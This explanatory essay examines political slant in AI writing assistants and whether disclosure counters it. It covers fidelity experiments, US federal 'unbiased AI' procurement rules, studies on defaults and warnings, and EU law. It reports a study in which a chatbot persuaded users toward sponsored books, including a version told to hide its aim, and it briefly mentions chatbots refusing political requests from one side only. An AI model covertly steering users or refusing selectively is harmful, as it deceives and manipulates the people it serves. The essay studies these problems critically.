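In Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*, product manager Paul Lambert explains that Google banned gendered pronouns from its tool's suggestions after a team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds and found none that was both unbiased and worthwhile. The ban affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which the tool would have suggested something. LinkedIn also avoided gendered pronouns in its message suggestions.

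Withholding suggestions was easy here because a short list of words covered the problem. No such list covers opinions about immigration, so a company would need software to recognise them, and its mistakes could create a slant. Suppose a model produces 50 suggestions for each side, and a filter blocks 90% of those for one side but only 60% of those for the other. The writer would see 5 suggestions for the first side and 20 for the second, so 80% would favour the second. Fisher and colleagues warn of the same problem with chatbots that refuse political requests from only one side.

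A default also isn't neutral when a company leaves out topics for its own benefit, though doing so may be sensible business. According to Global News, Google had banned its predictive tools from mentioning its business rivals, as well as tragic events and racial slurs.

### Fidelity: keeping the writer's opinion

Röttger and colleagues tested whether a company could achieve fidelity just by telling the model to preserve the writer's position. This follow-up to their British study had 769 new writers and 2,543 readers. The models worked from bullet points, the input that had led them to exaggerate people's opinions most. Each writer dealt with three political proposals, one under each of three conditions.

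With only its usual instructions, the model made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. In another condition, the researchers added 113 words explaining that AI has this effect and that most writers dislike it, and telling the model not to distort the writer's position. The exaggeration was 6.2 points in that condition, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 2.5 points for the improvement, so the instruction may have removed anywhere from none to about a third of the exaggeration. The models dated from 2025, and current ones may follow such an instruction better.

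In the third condition, the model wrote ten drafts. A reward model, a program trained to predict people's ratings, estimated what position readers would see in each draft. A second reward model used the bullet points to estimate what position readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph. The software then chose the draft with the smallest weighted gap between how extreme the two estimated positions seemed. This cut the exaggeration to 3.4 points, less than half its previous level.

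However, writers liked the more faithful drafts less. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% when the model had only its usual instructions. The AI's paragraphs still made writers seem more confident and clearer than their own paragraphs did, but the effect was about 27% smaller. Readers tend to see confident, clear writers as more extreme, so it is hard to reduce one impression without the others.

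This is a problem for one of Thaler and Sunstein's proposals. When planners can't tell which default is best for people, they suggest choosing the one that the fewest people opt out of. A company that applied this rule to its writing assistant would keep the version that exaggerates people's opinions, because more writers accept it. Röttger and colleagues similarly expect developers to have little incentive to fix the problem unless someone finds a way around the trade-off.

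Even the selection method involved a judgement about which errors matter more. More writers had objected to seeming too extreme than too moderate, so the researchers set a penalty of 0.688 for each point a draft was too extreme and 0.448 for each point it was too moderate. A draft 5 points too extreme therefore had a penalty of 3.44, and one 7 points too moderate had a penalty of 3.14. The software would choose the second, although it was further from the writer's position.

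The method also worked better on average than for any one person. On held-out examples, the reward model's predictions of how readers would see the writer's own paragraph were off by an average of 9.3 points. Asking writers where they stand and letting them correct the answer might be more accurate.

Fidelity also gives no guidance when the writer hasn't yet taken a position. An assistant could guess the writer's position from old messages. This would be a form of what Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality, in which a system mirrors its user's leanings. They warn that this may reinforce people's biases. It could also tie people to opinions they have since abandoned, so an assistant that aims for fidelity should rely on the current draft instead.

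### Equal room, public opinion and evidence

Giving each view equal space suits someone who asks for the main arguments before making up their mind. Fisher and colleagues call this approach reasonable pluralism, a term they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls, but they point out that Rawls left "reasonable" vague, so somebody has to decide which views deserve space. When the researchers asked models about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they thought a direct answer was appropriate, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 69% of the time. GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time.

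Inline suggestions are hard to balance because a single sentence rarely has room for both sides. The assistant could pick a side at random for each suggestion, with equal odds, but one in 16 writers who saw five suggestions would then see all five favour the same side (2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625). A writer who has already decided what to argue also doesn't want half of the suggestions to support the other side.

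Matching public opinion resembles another of Thaler and Sunstein's proposals, to set the default that most people would choose if they had to decide. They see a risk of circularity, because what the majority chooses may depend on the default. Likewise, if an assistant shifts people's opinions and the company then adjusts it to the latest poll, the assistant will be matching opinions that it helped to create. The company would also have to choose whose opinion to match, since opinion in one town may differ from opinion in the country. And where 95% of people agree, a dissenter would see their own view in only one suggestion out of 20, even though they may need the most help.

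Evidence is a better guide to facts than to decisions. The studies in the speed-limit example show that injuries fell, but not how much extra driving time is worth accepting to prevent one. Fisher and colleagues note that treating all sides alike may mean including less reliable information, so giving each side equal room can conflict with following the evidence. Following the evidence can also conflict with fidelity to what the writer said. If the resident wrongly writes that the lower limit would add ten minutes to every journey, a faithful rewrite keeps the mistake and an evidence-based one removes it. The assistant could instead leave the sentence alone and flag the claim beside it, so that the writer decides.

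No single meaning of "neutral" works for every task. Fidelity to the writer's view makes most sense for rewrites, because the writer has already said what they think. For unrequested suggestions on a contested issue, silence is the safer default until the writer takes a side. Whatever the task, the software shouldn't add factual claims that the evidence contradicts. These rules don't define "contested", and whoever defines it has considerable power.

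### Users, companies and employers

Writers could set the default themselves. A settings page might let them turn off suggestions on political topics, have the assistant follow their position, or ask for opposing arguments. Bovens sees little wrong with people setting up nudges for themselves, or knowingly choosing a partner or employer who will nudge them.

But many people would keep the default settings, so the company would still decide for them. It could require everyone to choose during installation, though Thaler and Sunstein's objection to forced choice would apply. People would also have to choose before seeing how the options affect their writing. And a setting can't protect people from a slant that neither they nor the company has noticed.

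Competition could help if users could switch to an assistant with a different slant. Fisher and colleagues call this neutrality through diversity, on the model of a country with many newspapers. They formally require the variance of different systems' answers to exceed some threshold. But variance measures only how far apart the answers are, so a group of assistants could meet this requirement and still lean to one side. On a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), assistants that scored 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would be as diverse as ones that scored 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but only the second group would be balanced around the middle. Audits have found that leading models lean in similar directions, so switching may change little. If a real choice did develop, many people would probably pick an assistant that agreed with them.

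Companies know most about their products and can change them fastest, but they don't agree on what neutrality means. Fisher and colleagues cite Anthropic's instructions from early 2025 as an example of telling a model to avoid subjective political questions, which is a form of silence. Anthropic's later test rewards equal help for both parties, which is closer to fidelity. OpenAI's test penalises one-sided coverage, which is closer to equal room. A company that publishes a score on such a test should therefore also publish what its assistant is supposed to do when a user writes about a contested issue.

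An employer has a stronger claim to set the default when staff write on its behalf. A charity that campaigns for lower speed limits can reasonably give its press office an assistant that argues for them. It has no such claim over an employee's message to a union or reply to a staff survey, even if the employee uses the same software. Consent is also weaker at work, because few people consider a job's writing software when deciding whether to take it. An employer could address these problems by applying its instructions only to official documents and telling staff what the instructions are.

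One objection to government nudges, which the philosopher Andreas Schmidt examines, is that they are less conspicuous than taxes or mandates, so citizens find it harder to control a government that uses them. A state that chose the slant of everyone's writing assistant would be an extreme case, because it could influence the messages in which people criticise it. Fisher and colleagues note that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers companies' decisions about content, so it may limit what the government can require of them. Governments have more freedom to set requirements for the software they buy for their own use.

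### The US government's rules for its own AI

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that the order aims to stop agencies from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", including "diversity, equity, and inclusion". Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

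In its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies how to apply the order and sets out both principles. The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

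Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies also had to review existing contracts and had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reported that companies could lose federal contracts if their models seemed to break the rules. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on applying the memo to its own purchases.

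The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause for AI. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency made some of the changes that industry groups had asked for and set the clause to take effect on October 19, 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some commenters on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Later that month, the Pentagon issued its own guidance to the officials who buy its AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

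The two principles combine different meanings of neutrality. Truth-seeking is a version of matching the evidence. The exception for judgements that a user prompts allows for fidelity, so a federal speechwriter could still ask for a partisan draft. But the order also takes a position on a contested issue by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological bias. A later administration could keep the word "neutrality" and name a different example.

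The wording also fits chatbots better than inline suggestions. The truth-seeking principle covers responses to "user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", but someone who pauses mid-sentence hasn't asked for either. The neutrality principle prohibits only judgements that developers build in intentionally, so a slant inherited from the training text might not violate it.

Even a deliberate slant might fall under the exception. A developer could argue that its judgements are "readily accessible" because the employee can read every suggestion before accepting it. But reading suggestions one at a time doesn't reveal the slant. An agency enforcing the principle for writing assistants would have to audit them and require developers to disclose any slant to users.

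## Disclosure and warnings

The simplest remedy for a slanted assistant would be to tell people about the slant. Bovens wrote that nudges "typically work best in the dark", which suggests that disclosure should weaken them. Researchers have tested this on defaults for about a decade and on AI more recently, and in most of their experiments the influence persisted despite disclosure.

### Defaults that people know about

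In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) had participants fill in an imaginary advance directive, a form people use to tell doctors which treatments they want if they become too ill to say. It covered five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. The researchers had already ticked an answer to each question, favouring comfort on some forms and longer life on others.

When people did not know about the defaults, 46.9% of their answers favoured comfort if comfort was the default and 30.2% if longer life was the default, a gap of 17 percentage points. When the researchers explained the defaults beforehand, the gap was 10 points. People who learned about the defaults only after completing the first form then filled in a blank one, and the gap was still 11 points. The first form therefore continued to influence people after they knew about its defaults and could choose again.

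Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that disclosure may have weakened the defaults' effect but did not eliminate it. The weakening is uncertain because the groups appear to have been small; the reported percentages are consistent with 104 to 133 people in each. The notice also explained that other participants had the opposite default, so participants had no reason to take their own as advice. The researchers suspect that a default would keep even more of its effect if the notice said that policymakers considered it the best option.

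Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically deployed defaults*, ran seven experiments and also found that disclosure left defaults about as influential as before. In one, described in The Conversation's *Default choices have big impact*, the default favoured either a healthy drink or an indulgent one. Half of the participants were told what the default was meant to do, and they chose the same drinks as the other half. Disclosure did lead people to consider the default fairer and to be more interested in working again with whoever set it.

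*Ethically Deployed Defaults* attributes the result to people not knowing how to correct for a default. Even when they know about the default, they focus on reasons to keep it, much as the participants in the light-bulb experiments did. Asking people whether they preferred the default or the alternative reduced the default's effect.

*Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (2018), by Hendrik Bruns and others, tested larger sums in laboratories in Germany and the Netherlands. A default encouraged participants to give away €8 of their €10 fee. Michaelsen's *Transparency and nudging* (2024) reports that disclosure did not significantly change donations or make people feel more manipulated.

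A few experiments did find resistance. Michaelsen describes one in which disclosure reduced the share of people donating part of a 50-cent bonus from 62% to 50%. In another, Steffel and colleagues asked people to imagine buying an apartment. Disclosure made them choose fewer luxury extras but not fewer environmentally friendly ones. Perhaps people resist a default mainly when the notice reveals a purpose they don't share.

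Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 23 publications and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). In preregistered tests, the difference was only 0.04 and compatible with zero. Two corrections for publication bias put it just below zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. It also disappeared in an analysis of the studies that included a group with no nudge. The data are consistent with a true difference of about zero, at least for defaults, which supplied 88% of the results. Only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey.

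### Told is not the same as aware

Michaelsen points out that many participants don't take in the content of the notice. In several experiments, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In two others, about a third of participants spotted a preselected option when there was no notice about it, and almost 60% did when there was one.

Suppose a default has half as much effect on people who are aware of it, and a notice raises the share of people who are aware from a third to 60%. The average effect then falls from about 83% of full strength to 70%. This is a reduction of only about 16%, which a small experiment would miss, even though the notice works well for the people who take it in.

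The experiments may also have encouraged people to comply. In most of them, the researcher set the default and often benefited from it, for example when the default was to answer extra questions without pay. One notice told participants that going along would guarantee the success of the research. People who depend on researchers for payment may take that as an instruction. Users of a commercial writing assistant have less reason to please its developer, so they may react to disclosure differently.

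### Warnings about AI

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Dolan reports that neither warning reduced the shift in participants' attitudes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

Williams-Ceci had expected the warning to work because similar ones had helped people resist misinformation. But a slanted suggestion may be true, so people can't always discard it as they can a claim they learn is false. A warning also doesn't supply the arguments that the assistant left out.

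The result is stronger evidence against a warning or debriefing eliminating the shift in opinions than against either reducing it modestly. If the 1,097 participants were divided evenly among four groups (no assistant, an assistant alone, an assistant with a warning, and an assistant with a debriefing), a comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.12 standard deviations, even after adjusting for earlier opinions (with a correlation of 0.7). A warning that reduced the shift from 0.3 to 0.2 standard deviations could therefore easily go undetected.

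Röttger and colleagues tested warnings on 669 new British writers, measuring what the writers did with the text rather than their attitudes. A pop-up message appeared before the writers edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between that paragraph and their own. One version mentioned effects that writers tend to dislike, such as seeming more extreme. Another mentioned effects they tend to like, such as seeming clearer, and a third mentioned both. A control group saw no message.

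In the control group, writers edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 57.8% of the time. None of the messages reliably changed either figure. Each group had about 160 writers, with three paragraphs each, so the researchers could have missed a rise of around five percentage points in the editing rate.

Röttger and colleagues infer that ignorance probably doesn't explain why writers accept distorted text. But the message described what AI tends to do in general. A writer who knew that AI often makes people sound more extreme still had to judge whether a particular paragraph did so, without seeing how readers would react. Marking the places where the AI had strengthened a claim would better test whether writers mind the distortion.

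### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) labelled individual recommendations. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book, which they could keep, and randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some people used a search page that placed sponsored books near the top, and 22.4% of them chose one, about the share expected by chance. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% chose one. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them, 61.2% did.

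Another group used the same persuasive chatbot, but with a warning that it would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label on each of those. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points lower than without the warning and labels. The difference was not statistically significant, and the reported standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. At face value, the warning and labels removed about a sixth of the increase that the sales talk had produced over neutral listing.

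The researchers also asked people whether the system had been biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The average score was 17.9% with the ordinary persuasive chatbot and 9.5% with one instructed to hide its aim. The shares of people who noticed any bias were somewhat higher, at 22.3% and 14.6% respectively.

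Even with labels and a warning, the average score was only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may not have thought of sponsorship as bias. If so, some people who noticed the labels would have scored zero.

The experiments therefore tested different kinds of influence and measured different outcomes:

| Study | What people learned | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loewenstein and colleagues | How the forms used defaults | Imaginary medical choices | Gap of 10 or 11 points instead of 17 |
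| Steffel and colleagues | What the default was meant to do | Choices and perceived fairness | Choices mostly unchanged, fairness higher |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | That the suggestions were biased | Writers' attitudes | No detectable reduction in the shift |
| Röttger and colleagues | How AI tends to change a writer's image | Editing and preference for the AI's text | No reliable change |
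| Salvi and colleagues | Which books had sponsors | Book chosen | 55.5% instead of 61.2%, possibly chance |

None of these experiments placed a notice beside each slanted suggestion while people wrote. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team wondered whether people need help at that moment. The book labels are the closest parallel, and their result isn't encouraging, but disclosing who paid is different from disclosing which arguments are missing. Writers may also stop reading a notice that appears dozens of times an hour. The work by Steffel and colleagues suggests an alternative: having writers state their own view, or consider an opposing one, before the suggestions begin.

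### Why disclose an influence that survives disclosure?

A company's announcement that its assistant favours a policy may be worthwhile even if users' opinions shift as much as before, because users can refuse the assistant, outsiders can check its behaviour, and the company has to answer for that behaviour.

The experiments provide little evidence about refusal because researchers assigned people to an assistant or a chatbot and measured how it influenced them, not how many would have switched it off or chosen another. A study could give informed users those options and count how many used them. Refusal also requires a usable alternative, which employees may not have if their employer chooses the software.

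There is some evidence that disclosure could deter abuse by affecting a company's reputation. Steffel and colleagues found that people thought better of someone who disclosed a default in advance, and Michaelsen cites two experiments in which people thought worse of someone whose default they discovered later. In the book experiment, 30% to 39% of participants at first kept their book instead of taking a dollar. After they learned about the sponsorship, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in each group the chatbot had tried to persuade, including the one with labels. A drop that small would hardly deter a seller whose chatbot had nearly tripled the number of people choosing sponsored books.

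Thaler and Sunstein have defended nudges with a publicity principle taken from the philosopher John Rawls, which permits only influence that those responsible could defend openly to the people they influence. The experiments remove one excuse for secrecy, since a nudge that helps people will usually still work once they know about it. In the book experiment, the chatbot that hid its aim persuaded 40.7% of people, compared with 55.5% for the one with labels, presumably because it had to sell less aggressively.

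The same results show how little the principle protects individuals. It tests only whether the seller has reasons it can state in public, so a practice can pass even if customers can't resist it. A bookseller could openly defend labelled promotions, which are common in shops, yet most people who saw the labels still chose a promoted book.

The principle is more useful against a hidden instruction. A company that told its assistant to argue that social media is good for society would have to be willing to publish that instruction. If it expected users to object, the principle would rule the instruction out, however small its effect. But a company that only imagines defending the instruction is judging its own conduct, so actually publishing it is a stronger safeguard. The principle applies to an accidental slant only once somebody has found it.

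### Four ways to disclose a slant

Michaelsen distinguishes ethical reasons for transparency from political ones. To protect a person's autonomy, a notice should tell them that they are being influenced and in which direction. Holding an institution accountable requires information that the public can examine, even if few users read it. Forms of disclosure differ in which of these aims they achieve.

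A general label, such as "AI suggestions may be biased", is easy to add and covers biases that the company hasn't found. But it doesn't show users which way the suggestions lean, and if every product carries the same label, it can't help them choose between products. The warnings that researchers have tested are closest to this kind, and they had little effect.

A notice beside the suggestion could read, for example, "In tests, 80% of this assistant's suggestions on this topic favoured the policy." That would tell writers which way the suggestions lean, and how strongly. The company would first have to know the assistant's slant, and the notice itself may influence writers. Michaelsen describes an experiment in which a disclosure message influenced behaviour at least as much as the default it disclosed. A writer could likewise take "80%" as a sign that most sensible people support the policy.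 Researchers would have to test the wording before anyone relied on it.

Published instructions mainly help outsiders. Tsirtsis and colleagues used the instructions X published to trace the slant in "Explain this post" to one guideline. But instructions do not show whether the model itself is slanted, and outsiders need a way to confirm that the published version is the one in use.

An independent audit can measure a slant whatever its cause, and its report would be most useful to an employer or public agency choosing software for thousands of people. The report goes out of date when the company changes the model or the instructions, and a single score could hide opposite slants on different topics. An audit report alone also comes too late for a writer who has already started typing. Audits could supply the figures for notices shown alongside suggestions, so the two forms of disclosure work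 better together.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI's involvement in a text, but not of the text's slant. Providers must mark AI-generated or manipulated content, including text, so that others can detect it, unless the tool only assists with standard editing. Organisations that publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say that AI produced or altered it. As Tsirtsis and colleagues note, this second duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

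A newspaper columnist who accepts slanted suggestions, checks them and publishes the column under an editor's responsibility would therefore not need to label it. A label would inform readers that AI was involved, but it would not show them or the columnist which side the assistant favoured.

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the rest of the Act leaves the same gap. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the Act's examples of these include illegal, false or discriminatory content, and a subtle change to a user's opinion probably doesn't qualify. The Act classes systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but a general writing assistant isn't intended for that. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, also postponed the high-risk duties until at least December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on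 AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Tsirtsis and colleagues wrongly describe the AI Act as "not yet in force". Its ban on certain manipulative systems already applies, but does little to close the gap they identify because it requires significant harm.

The Digital Services Act is more promising for assistants built into social networks. Its Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A hidden instruction to favour one side might violate the article, though a court would first have to accept that a model's instructions are part of the interface's design. The article would be harder to apply to an accidental slant.

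The largest platforms' duty to assess systemic risks might also cover such assistants. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count biased editing as a systemic risk, partly because disinformation has to be false or misleading. But the law lists harm to civic discourse separately, and true statements could cause such harm if a platform systematically strengthened one side's posts. The lack of evidence is a harder problem. Tsirtsis and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown that biased edits harm public debate or change votes, and they cite a report that all platforms have abandoned a commitment to help fund an independent body to support researchers' access to data.

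They suggest that requiring disclosure of all AI-generated content might make readers more critical, and they call for research on whether it would. The experiments on warnings give little reason to expect much from such a label, although their participants were writers and shoppers, not readers of labelled posts. A duty to test assistants for directional bias and publish the results would address the slant more directly, and it wouldn't depend on users noticing a label.
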